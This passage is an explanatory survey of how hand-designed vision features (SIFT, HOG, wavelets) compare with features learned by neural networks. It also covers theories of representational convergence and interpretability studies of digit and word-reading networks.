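Here R is the match with the whole template, Pᵢ(q) is the match of part i at position q, vᵢ is the part's usual offset and dᵢ is a penalty for moving away from it. Suppose a part scores 4 in its usual place and 9 two cells away, and the penalty is 0.5 times the squared distance. The penalty for moving is then 2, so the model counts the part as 9 − 2 = 7 instead of 4. On VOC 2007, a standard test with 20 kinds of object, a HOG-based model had a mean average precision of 33.7 percent with parts and 25.2 percent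 without them. Mean average precision is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

These systems already learned a good deal from data. Clustering chose the visual words, and training set the weights in the part templates, so no engineer had to describe what a wheel looks like. Engineers designed the gradient measurements and the rules for combining them.

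### The 2012 ImageNet result

The ImageNet challenge was an annual contest in which programs learned from about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test image, because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five was the correct label.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the contest, reports that the winners in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features and had errors of 28.2 and 25.8 percent. In 2012, the best entry with hand-designed features, from the University of Tokyo, used Fisher vectors and had an error of 26.2 percent. AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, had an error of 16.4 percent, or 15.3 percent when trained with extra images. It had 60 million parameters and learned directly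 from the pixels' red, green and blue values.

The following year, the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks. Hand-designed features lasted slightly longer in object detection, where the 2013 winner used hand-designed colour descriptors and then rescored its detections with a network. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error in classification fell to 6.7 percent in 2014 and 2.25 percent in 2017, compared with about 5 percent for a trained person.

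As with the zip-code systems, the 2012 comparison changed the classifier as well as the features. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko, 2017) lists results that help separate the two effects. A linear classifier using Fisher vectors of SIFT descriptors named the correct category on its first guess for 54.3 percent of images. A neural network using the same kind of features reached 55.6 percent, and AlexNet reached 56.9 percent. Changing the classifier thus closed half the gap between the linear classifier and AlexNet. AlexNet's advantage in 2012 is therefore stronger evidence for the benefit of learning several layers on top of the measurements instead of one, and only weak evidence that gradient histograms were poor measurements. The same paper lists a later 200-layer network, ResNet-200, at 78.3 percent.

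### Writing hand-designed features as network layers

SIFT and HOG can be written as convolutional networks with weights fixed by hand. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) did this in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* because they wanted to reconstruct images from these descriptors. Reconstruction is easier if the program can calculate how each descriptor changes with each pixel, which network software does automatically.

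The brightness differences in the worked example come from two kernels, one horizontal and one vertical. A weighted combination of the two measures the gradient along any other direction. For "down and right", the combination is (horizontal + vertical)/√2, which correctly gives 14.1 for the lower right pixel. But it also gives 7.1 for the lower left pixel, whose gradient points directly right and belongs in another entry.

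To remove this false reading, Mahendran and Vedaldi subtract 0.71 times the gradient's strength and apply a ReLU. The lower left pixel becomes 7.1 − 7.1 = 0. The lower right pixel becomes 14.1 − 10 = 4.1, and dividing by 1 − 0.71 restores its original value of 14.1. The method is exact for the directions in the example and approximate for directions in between.

The remaining steps are simpler. Summing the values in a cell is another convolution, and many networks of the time had a layer that normalised activations. A ReLU can also compute SIFT's cap, because the smaller of x and 0.2 equals 0.2 − ReLU(0.2 − x).

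One operation is unusual for a network because the amount subtracted before the ReLU depends on the strength of the gradient at that pixel, whereas an ordinary unit has a fixed bias. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore added some non-standard components, and the resulting networks were numerically indistinguishable from standard SIFT and HOG software. Their version of SIFT computes only the descriptors, on a regular grid, and leaves out the search for distinctive points.

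Girshick and colleagues likewise expressed deformable part models as a convolutional network. The templates become convolutions. The search for each part's best position becomes max pooling, which keeps the highest activation in a neighbourhood, with an added penalty for distant positions. Another convolution adds the parts together at their usual offsets, and a final maximum chooses between views of the object.

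They then replaced HOG with the output of AlexNet's fifth layer, and precision on VOC 2007 rose from 33.7 to 44.4 percent with eight parts per view. The model reached 43.3 percent without parts, so the parts added only 1.1 points, compared with 8.5 points on HOG. The researchers suspected that the learned features already acted as parts, since some responded to cat heads, human faces or the upper left quarter of a circle. When they removed the explicit parts and let each learned feature shift by a cell, precision rose to 45.2 percent.

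This comparison gives the learned features one advantage, because AlexNet had already trained on the labelled ImageNet photographs and HOG requires no training. It still shows that a learned layer could make a hand-designed stage almost redundant. The detector R-CNN, which also used AlexNet's layers but adjusted their weights for detection, reached 54.2 percent.

### Replacing learned layers with fixed ones

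Oyallon and colleagues made the opposite change, replacing a network's early layers with a scattering transform, which has no learned weights. It uses wavelets, small wave-like patterns that each have a direction and a scale. The program slides each wavelet over the image, takes the size of the response and averages it over a small region:

S₁ = |x ∗ ψ| ∗ φ

Here x is the image, ψ is the wavelet, φ is the averaging window and ∗ means convolution. The program takes the absolute value before averaging because the raw response swings between positive and negative and would otherwise average out to zero. Averaging loses fine detail, so the program also applies a second set of wavelets to |x ∗ ψ| before averaging.

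With three scales and eight directions, this produces 1 plain average, 24 values from single wavelets and 192 from pairs, for a total of 217 numbers per colour at each position on a coarse grid. The single-wavelet values resemble SIFT's histograms, since both measure the strength of oriented changes over a region, while the values from pairs retain information that SIFT discards.

The table compares systems whose first stage is hand-designed or fixed with networks that learned all their layers. The systems that use a scattering transform learned everything above it. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

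| First stage and what follows it | Test | Accuracy | Fully learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT and Fisher vectors, then a neural classifier | ImageNet, first guess | 55.6% | 56.9% (AlexNet) |
| Scattering, then six learned layers | ImageNet, first guess | 57.0% | 56.9% (AlexNet) |
| Scattering, then a 10-layer ResNet | ImageNet, first guess | 68.7% | 68.9% (ResNet-18) |
| Scattering, then a wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, all 50,000 training images | 93.1% | 96.0% (best wide ResNet) |
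| Scattering, then a wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, 500 training images | 54.7% | 46.5% (similar wide ResNet) |
| Scattering, then a wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, 100 training images | 38.9% | 34.7% (similar wide ResNet) |

On ImageNet, the fixed stage barely reduced accuracy. With very few training images it helped, presumably because the network did not have to learn about edges and directions from scarce examples. On the full CIFAR-10 collection it lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Oyallon and colleagues noted that they used training settings other researchers had tuned for learning from pixels, so better settings might have recovered some of the loss. But *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) reports that a significant gap remained between hybrids and fully trained networks even after later improvements.

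Removing learning from the later layers lowered accuracy far more. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell 8.4 points, to 84.7 percent, when a simpler classifier replaced the ResNet after scattering. On Caltech-101, another image collection, a linear classifier reached 62.8 percent on the scattering output alone and 82.9 percent when three learned layers processed that output first.

Hand-designed early measurements could replace a network's first layers with little loss in performance, at least in networks of 2017. Hand-designed ways of combining those measurements, including Fisher vectors and deformable parts, performed much worse than deeper learned layers. Both kinds of hand-designed stage can be written as network operations, so they differ in how well they perform.

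### Expressible does not mean learned

Showing that a network could compute SIFT does not show that any trained network does, since convolutional networks can also express many functions that would be useless for recognition. Mahendran and Vedaldi did no training, and they noted that the filters in their rewritten descriptors were "much sparser and simpler" than those in learned networks.

The objection holds for the rewriting results, which explain why a network could learn gradient histograms without any new components but cannot show that it did.

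The scattering experiments are harder to dismiss because they compared trained systems. Replacing the early layers with fixed wavelets barely reduced accuracy on ImageNet, which suggests that those layers don't learn anything indispensable that wavelets miss. But Oyallon and colleagues trained the later layers from scratch on the wavelet output, so those layers could have adapted to features quite different from the ones early layers usually learn. Similar accuracy therefore shows that the fixed stage preserves enough information for the task, but not that it responds to images as learned layers do or plays the same causal role.

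A stricter test would replace a trained network's early layers with the scattering transform and a simple linear conversion, leaving the later layers unchanged. If the network still worked, its original early layers must have computed something close to the scattering transform. Researchers can also inspect the learned kernels directly. AlexNet's first layer contains oriented filters that look much like hand-designed edge detectors.

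Oyallon and colleagues examined the first learned layer above the scattering transform in their six-layer system. Each input to this layer has a known direction and scale, which made it possible to describe what the layer had learned. Its weights varied smoothly with direction, making its output less sensitive to small rotations. When they re-expressed the weights as waves across the eight directions and set 80 percent of the resulting numbers to zero, accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points without retraining.

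### Fixed components in 2025 and 2026

Leading image-recognition models no longer compute SIFT or HOG, but engineers still choose some steps before learning begins. DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model that Meta released in 2025, divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a learned layer converts the pixels in each patch into a list of numbers. Engineers chose the patch size, the scaling of the pixel values and the formula that encodes each patch's position, but none of these measures an edge or a shape.

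SIFT remains useful for geometry. To build a three-dimensional model from photographs, a program must find the same physical point in several pictures. The point's precise position matters more than the kind of object it belongs to. SIFT was designed for this kind of matching, and COLMAP, a widely used program for building such models, has long used it by default. Learned systems are now an alternative. VGGT, a network released in 2025, estimates camera positions and depth directly from a set of photographs, without a separate step that matches hand-designed descriptors.

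## Theoretical reasons to expect agreement or disagreement

SIFT, HOG and AlexNet's first layer all respond to changes of brightness in particular directions, and so do many neurons in the visual cortex. Denker's team and Lowe both borrowed ideas from biology, which explains part of the similarity, but borrowing can't explain AlexNet, whose weights came from training. Some theorists suggest that all these systems face a similar problem and that edge detectors are a good solution to it. A researcher can test such an idea by writing the problem as a formula and working out which features solve it.

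### Why sparse codes produce edge detectors

The best-known result of this kind dates from 1996, when Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a program to describe small patches of natural scenes. The program represents each patch as a sum of patterns. Training sets the patterns, and the program then works out how much of each one a given patch needs. It has no labels, and nobody tells it to look for edges. A companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), gives the quantity to minimise as

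E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σᵢ)

Here I is the patch, φᵢ is one of the patterns and aᵢ is the amount of it. The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over all pixels. The second term penalizes active patterns. In it, σᵢ is the typical size of aᵢ, S is a penalty function and λ sets the penalty's weight. Olshausen and Field got similar results with all three penalty functions they tried, which included |x| and log(1 + x²).

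These functions favour sparse codes, in which only a few patterns are active for any one patch. Suppose two codes describe a patch equally well, one with amounts of 1 and 0 and the other with amounts of 0.71 and 0.71. With S = |x| and each σᵢ equal to 1, the penalty is 1 for the first code and about 1.4 for the second.

If a patch contains one short edge, a single edge-shaped pattern in the right place can describe it. Waves that stretch across the whole patch can also describe it, but many of them must add up at the edge and cancel everywhere else, and every active wave adds to the penalty. Natural scenes contain edges at all positions, angles and sizes, so the set of patterns with the lowest penalty covers them all.

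Olshausen and Field gave 192 patterns random starting values and trained them on about 400,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, taken from ten photographs of the American Northwest. The vast majority became small striped patterns, each with its own position, angle and width. They resembled the patterns that drive simple cells in the visual cortex, but were only about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells' patterns.

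Principal components analysis, which engineers used in character recognition as the Karhunen-Loève transform, gives a very different result. On natural images, it finds waves that fill the whole patch. The method looks for patterns at right angles to one another that capture as much of the variation between patches as possible, and it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. In photographs, these correlations depend mainly on how far apart the pixels are and much less on where they lie, and waves best fit such statistics.

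Pairwise correlations record how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up, and an edge is a place where waves of many sizes line up. Olshausen and Field confirmed that the method misses this information. When they scrambled the alignment, which turns a photograph into cloudy noise without edges, the components looked the same as before.

The edge detectors that the sparse coding program learns depend on natural scenes as well as on the formula. When trained on artificial images made from known components, the program recovered those components in all three tests, which used single pixels, full-width gratings and small striped patches. A sparse learner with different data would therefore develop different features.

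This is a strong reason to expect rediscovered features in the first layer of a vision system, but a much weaker reason to expect a loop detector. The program has only one layer of patterns, and Olshausen and Field left the later stages of vision as an open problem. A digit classifier is also trained to reduce wrong answers, with no explicit reward for sparseness.

### Why symmetry produces waves

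Waves can also be the best features if the learner's task is to ignore a transformation. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) studied networks whose output stays the same under every transformation in a group. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the quarter turns of a wheel. They proved that, under certain conditions, the weights of such a network must match the group's Fourier transform, up to a linear transformation. For the wheel, that transform consists of waves around the rim.

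A small example shows why an edge detector fails here. Suppose that four sensors around a wheel read (3, 1, 0, 0). After a quarter turn, they read (0, 3, 1, 0). A unit that subtracts the second reading from the first and squares the result gives (3 − 1)² = 4 before the turn and (0 − 3)² = 9 after it. Now take the weights (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which are a cosine and a sine wave sampled at four points, and add the squares of the two results:

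- Before the turn, the sum is (3 − 0)² + (1 − 0)² = 10.
- After the turn, the sum is (0 − 1)² + (3 − 0)² = 10.

The other two quarter turns also give 10. Marchetti and colleagues treat such a pair as one unit with complex numbers as weights.

They also showed that the weights can reveal a symmetry that nobody specified. They trained networks to give the same output for pairs of inputs related by an unknown transformation. They then used the weights to recover the complete table of how the transformations combine, for three groups. This usually worked even after they added a good deal of noise to the inputs.

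The theorem fits the small network that learned modular addition by a Fourier method, because numbers in modular addition wrap around like the hours on a clock. It fits image classifiers less well, because photographs don't wrap around, most networks don't use complex weights, and the filters in a vision network's early layers cover small areas, whereas the theorem predicts waves that cover the whole input. Marchetti and colleagues list the last two mismatches as limitations and add that they don't know whether the theory extends to the attention mechanism in transformers.

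Engineers have used both waves and edge detectors, so learning either would count as a rediscovery. Which of the two a network should learn depends on its objective and its data.

### Why data alone cannot identify the features

In both cases, something besides the data (a penalty on active patterns or a requirement of invariance) singles out certain features. Without it, a learner faces a basic obstacle.

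Suppose that two hidden factors determine how a handwritten 1 looks, with z₁ setting its slant and z₂ its thickness. The factors are independent, and each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a pair of values is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre, so a plot of many pairs is a round cloud. We can rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get two new factors:

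u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The rotation turns the pair (3, 1) into (1.41, 2.83). The squared distance from the origin is 10 in both cases, so the two pairs are equally likely. The cloud looks the same after the rotation, and u₁ and u₂ again follow independent bell curves.

We could build a second image generator that picks u₁ and u₂ at random, converts them back to slant and thickness, and draws the digit. It would produce the same images as the first generator, equally often. A learner that has only the images therefore can't tell which pair the generator used, however many images it has. People, though, would call slant and thickness the real factors and would find u₂, a mixture of the two, rather odd.

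A similar problem arises even when the cloud isn't round. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be mixed, in infinitely many ways, into new factors that have the same distribution but each depend on all the old ones. For example, if each factor were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the cloud would be a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees would turn it into a diamond, but other ways of mixing the factors would leave the distribution unchanged.

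For the square, one can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the result and then reverse the stretching. For example, the pair (0.5, 0.84) stretches to about (0, 1), rotates to (−0.71, 0.71) and returns to the square at (0.24, 0.76). This procedure maps the square onto itself and keeps the points evenly spread, but each new coordinate depends on both original factors.

Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its features follows one underlying factor. "Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that if the factors are independent, a second set of factors, each a mixture of the original ones, could have produced the same distribution of images. A representation that is disentangled for the first set is thoroughly mixed for the second, and no one can tell from the images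 alone which set is correct. So no method can recover the true factors from unlabelled data in every possible case.

Locatello and colleagues also tested this in practice by training more than 12,000 models with six methods meant to separate factors, on seven collections of images whose factors were known. The random starting values and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also did not find a way to identify the models that separated the factors well without using the true factors.

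### Assumptions that make the features identifiable

The theorem applies to arbitrary data, but real data may have more structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that a model may then naturally learn the true factors rather than a mixture of them.

It is enough to assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and that each measurement is a weighted sum of them. This rules out stretching, so the difference between a square and a diamond becomes informative because the sides of the square show where the axes are. Independent component analysis uses this to recover the factors, except for their order and scale. Locatello and colleagues note that the guarantee generally fails when the factors combine nonlinearly, as slant and thickness do in an image.

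Sparsity can also be enough to recover the original factors. If two factors are rarely active together, most points lie close to one axis or the other, forming a cross. Sparse coding can then use its penalty to find the axes. For a point at (1, 0), the penalty is 1 on the correct axes but 1.41 on axes rotated by 45 degrees. Marchetti and colleagues cite several theorems that give conditions under which sparse coding recovers the original patterns.

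The idea that the hidden factors behind the data are sparse is an assumption about the world, and it could be false. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) separates it from the more general idea that all observations come from a common set of hidden factors, which could be true even if those factors were not sparse. If they were not, a sparse learner would still produce a list of features, but those features might not be the factors that generated the data.

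Labels also help, but they constrain only the output. The architecture adds further constraints. For example, a ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the values that enter it changes what the layer computes. This is some reason to expect features to line up with units, although superposition can work against it.

### The case for convergence

Two broader hypotheses hold that the world has enough structure to push different learners towards the same representations. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in a 2021 essay, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It has three parts:

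- For most systems, a short summary contains nearly all the information that matters far away from the system.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- A wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same summaries.

A container of gas illustrates the first part. It holds an enormous number of molecules, but almost all of their effect on the rest of the room depends on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. A network predicting events in the room would have little use for any other information about the gas. The three parts can fail separately. In particular, learners could all arrive at the same summaries, but not the ones people use.

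*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the events that produced them correspond to the world outside.

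"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that many representations are good enough for one task but fewer are good enough for a thousand, so models trained on more tasks have less room to differ. It also argues that the best solution is more likely to be among those a larger model can express.

Their evidence comes from comparing which inputs different models treat as similar. They used Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model placed nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model placed nearest to it. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Better language models had higher scores with vision models, even though the language models had learned only from text. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled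 one another more.

### The case against tidy concepts

Smolensky (1988) gave a reason to doubt that the parts of a neural network would match human concepts. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, which discusses networks as models of human intuition, he proposed that a concept such as "loop" corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. The units work at a finer level, which he called subconceptual.

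He also proposed that complete, formal and precise descriptions of such a system are generally possible only at this finer level. Descriptions in terms of concepts would be incomplete, informal or only approximately correct. He compared the finer level to quantum mechanics and the conceptual level to classical mechanics, whose laws are useful approximations of the exact quantum laws.

The first proposal is compatible with much of today's interpretability research, in which researchers look for features along directions as well as in single units. The second is the greater challenge, because it implies that even an accurate list of nameable features might not fully explain the network's behaviour. Smolensky presented both as hypotheses and did not try to prove them.

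A subconceptual feature may still have a description, even if most people wouldn't recognize it. His example is a network that turns English verbs into the past tense and represents "go" as a pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Few speakers of English think in these terms, but linguists do, and the network's designers took these hand-designed features from linguistic theory.

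Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that, across the history of AI, methods relying on large amounts of computation eventually beat those that build in human knowledge. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. In vision, he wrote, researchers once searched for edges or SIFT features, "but today all this is discarded". He also called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and said researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

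Results in object recognition support Sutton's advice to engineers. They give less support to the claim about complexity, since AlexNet learned oriented filters on its own and fixed wavelets could replace a network's early layers. Sutton also acknowledges that modern networks still use convolution and some built-in invariances, and the work on symmetry shows that invariance can determine which features a network learns. His examples show which methods won, but he doesn't examine what the winning systems contain.

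### New tests of the Platonic hypothesis

Of these arguments, the Platonic hypothesis makes the most measurable prediction, and researchers have tested it repeatedly. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger models can appear more alike than they are. Some similarity measures give unrelated representations a positive score, which rises as the number of units grows relative to the number of examples. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance than models with fewer layers.

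To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, and recomputed the best score each time. For each of 204 pairs of vision and language models, they counted only how far the real score exceeded a level that shuffled scores rarely reach. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares the whole arrangement of the inputs at once. The correction reduced its correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

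They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so whether models converge on the overall arrangement of inputs remains an open question.

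Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned the evidence from neighbours too. The original test used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions. In such a small collection, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be the only other vehicles. With millions of images, a vision model can find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same make of car, so their neighbours no longer match even though both choices are reasonable.

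When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The images and text still agreed when the researchers counted the nearest one percent of the collection as neighbours, so the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

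Huh and colleagues had reported that alignment rises with ability, but this trend also weakened in recent language models. It did not continue on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, and it continued only partly on tests closer to predicting text.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models and finds an average CKA of 0.864 among untrained ones but only 0.612 among trained ones. Training made these models less alike, so their remaining similarity may come largely from a common architecture and similar data. Shuffling the inputs might not reveal that source, because two untrained networks with similar designs can arrange the same inputs in similar ways.

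Researchers still disagree about how much of the convergence hypothesis remains credible. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that the Platonic version of this claim is unclear, because a probability distribution over events in the world is not itself a representation that a model could approach. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between models.

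### Agreement between networks is not agreement with people

Even complete convergence on these measures wouldn't settle which features the models learn. The measures compare how similar different inputs are in each model's representation, and rotating the representation's axes doesn't change those similarities.

Suppose that network A has one unit for loops and one for vertical strokes. Network B has the same representation rotated by 45 degrees:

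| Digit | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| 9 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

We measure the similarity of two digits by multiplying their first numbers together, multiplying their second numbers together, and adding the results. In both networks, the similarity is 0 between the 0 and the 1, and 1 between the 9 and either of the others. The networks agree perfectly on these similarities, but neither unit in B detects loops or strokes. The loop is still present in B as the direction 0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are now B's two units, but the similarities don't show that this direction is more important than any other.

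Networks may also learn the same features as each other for reasons unrelated to how people see. If a scanner had left a faint grey line on every 9 in a training set, two networks could learn to rely on that line. They would match each other closely and might even develop the same unit to detect it, while a person reading the same digits would look at the loop.

The comparison between images and text is more informative about people, because people wrote the text. DINOv2, the main vision model that Koepke and colleagues used, learned from images without captions. Its agreement with language models on broad categories is therefore some evidence that it groups images roughly as human language does. This evidence covers categories only down to about the level of "car" or "dog", so we can infer little from it about the smaller parts that a network might use to recognise one.

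Huh and colleagues also cite experiments in which networks' measurements of visual similarity agreed with people's judgements. These experiments compare networks with people directly, but only on similarities. A person and network B could agree that a 9 resembles both a 0 and a 1, and that a 0 and a 1 are nothing alike, even if only the person relied on loops and strokes.

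## What networks trained to read digits and words contain

Researchers can't tell from theory alone what a digit network contains, so they have to look inside one. Reading is a good task for comparing learned features with hand-designed ones because engineers left detailed lists of what they measured in digits, and psychologists did the same for words.

*Neural Networks and Deep Learning* describes a hypothetical digit network in which four middle units each detect one piece of a 0, and the network answers "0" when all four are active. The book uses this example to explain why ten output units work better than four that give the answer in binary, because the shape of a stroke is obviously connected to whether the digit is a 0 but has no obvious connection to a bit in a binary number. 3Blue1Brown similarly hoped that the first middle layer would detect edges and the second would detect loops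 and lines.

### A digit network without edge detectors

The follow-up lesson, 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, examines the trained network, which classified about 96 percent of new images correctly. Each unit in the first middle layer has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, which can be drawn as a 28 by 28 picture. These pictures looked almost random, with some loose blobs, rather than each showing the hoped-for short edge. The network also classified random noise as a 5, as confidently as it classified real 5s.

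A network can tell digits apart without detecting their parts. For example, on a 3 by 3 grid, we can draw a 1 as the middle column and a 0 as the eight outer cells. Only the 1 has ink in the centre cell, so a unit with a weight of 1 on that cell and 0 on all the others separates them. The unit fails on a 1 drawn in the left column, but training won't correct this if every 1 in the training set is centred. With real handwriting, the useful evidence is spread over many pixels, and the weights that combine it can look like a blob.

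3Blue1Brown similarly explains that the training digits were all centred and about the same size, and that the network was never trained to give anything but confident answers. It had never processed an image that wasn't a digit, so its training didn't determine how it should respond to noise.

The architecture doesn't favour local patterns either, because nothing in it records which pixels are neighbours. If we shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, people would see only speckle, but the network would learn just as well, because each weight would just belong to a pixel in a different place. The network doesn't have to learn edges, but it still could, because nearby pixels in real digits tend to have similar values.

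These units may represent features that have no short description. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from inspecting the weights of one unit at a time, which could miss a loop feature that lies along a direction involving several units.

### Small kernels that are hard to name

A convolutional network, such as LeCun's zip-code reader, can detect only small patterns in its first layer. A later chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* trains one whose first layer has 20 kernels of 5 by 5 weights. Including one bias each, the kernels have 520 parameters, compared with 23,550 for a fully connected first layer of 30 units. The chapter's best system classified 9,967 of 10,000 test digits correctly.

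Many of the kernels have distinct light and dark regions, which shows that the network learned something about the layout of the image. Michael Nielsen, the book's author, found it hard to say more. He noted that the kernels were certainly not Gabor filters, the striped patterns that engineers had often used and that resemble what sparse coding learns from natural scenes.

The architecture didn't constrain the 25 weights in each kernel, and the trained kernels didn't look like Gabor filters, the engineers' standard choice. But a kernel can detect edges without being a neat Gabor filter. One that is light on the left and dark on the right will respond to some vertical edges, even if its weights are untidy. Some of the 20 kernels could therefore be rough versions of hand-designed detectors. Measuring their responses to lines at different angles would test this better than looking at them.

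### An exact breakdown of a digit classifier

Weights are hard to interpret partly because each unit passes its weighted sum through a function such as σ or ReLU, which complicates the relationship between the pixels and the answer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoided this by using a bilinear layer. Each of its units computes two weighted sums of the input x and multiplies them:

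g = (a · x)(b · x)

Here a and b are two lists of weights, and a · x is the weighted sum of the inputs. The other layers of their digit classifier have no activation function, so the score for each digit depends only on products of pairs of pixels. Standard algebra can rewrite such a score as

score = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each v, called an eigenvector, is a pattern that covers the whole image. Its eigenvalue λ sets how strongly the pattern counts for the digit, or against it if λ is negative.

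With only two pixels, a score of 2x₁x₂ becomes

2x₁x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

If the pixels are 3 and 1, both sides equal 6, because the right side is 8 − 2. The first pattern raises the score when both pixels are bright, and the second lowers it when their brightness differs. The rewritten formula always gives the same score as the original layer.

A model with 512 such patterns per digit relies on only a few of them. For the digit 5, the two most important positive patterns detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom segment. The negative patterns are less intuitive, but they generally detect signs that the digit is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. The strongest negative pattern for a 4 detects ink that would turn the 4 into a 9.

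Other patterns resemble whole digits. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier paper, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) reported that many of the patterns for 0, 2, 3 and 6 looked like the full digit, while those for 4 and 5 emphasised parts of it. Keeping just ten patterns per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent. In the later paper, the top patterns of models trained from different starting points had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical.

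Pearce and colleagues tested whether the patterns affect the model's answer. Without running the model or training anything, they used the patterns to calculate a faint mask that should make the model read other digits as a 3. Adding the mask to test images lowered accuracy much more than adding a scrambled version did, and the model answered "3" more often.

Most of these patterns count as rediscovered features. The whole-digit patterns amount to template matching, one of the engineers' simplest methods, and the others detect strokes, as Denker's templates did. Unlike Denker's templates, each pattern works at only one place in the image. When the researchers shifted the training digits by up to seven pixels, the model learned separate copies of the same pattern for different locations, whereas a convolutional network would have needed only one copy.

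Some patterns are harder to name. One pattern for the digit 1 combines 1s with different slants. The top positive pattern for the same digit responds most strongly to 4s, and a negative pattern that detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels the error. "Detects a 1" describes that top pattern poorly, even though the patterns together recognise 1s well.

This classifier is fully connected, like 3Blue1Brown's, so architecture can't be the whole reason its parts are easier to recognise. Two differences are that Pearce and colleagues looked at directions instead of single units and added random noise during training. Without noise, the patterns were grainy and had large values near the border, where digits rarely have ink. In the earlier paper, a model trained with noise and a penalty on large weights was about as accurate as one trained with neither, but its patterns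 were much cleaner and easier to name.

The parts researchers find also depend on the method they choose. The algebra requires the patterns for each digit to be at right angles to one another, but the network's own features need not be. In the two-pixel example, the same computation can be written exactly as one product or as a difference of two squares. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning.

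### What psychologists expected in a reading network

To read words, a network needs the order of the letters as well as their identities, because FORM and FROM contain the same four letters. Psychologists proposed two main kinds of code for this:

- In a contextual code, detectors respond to pairs of letters, called bigrams. FORM contains "O before R" and FROM contains "R before O".
- In a positional code, detectors respond to a letter at a particular place in the word, such as R in second place.

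*Deep generative learning of location-invariant visual word recognition* describes a hierarchy, proposed by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, in which successive detectors respond to larger and larger fragments of words. In the model that Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020) present in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, a neuron's response to a string of letters is a weighted sum of its responses to the individual letters. This model was enough to explain how well people read jumbled words.

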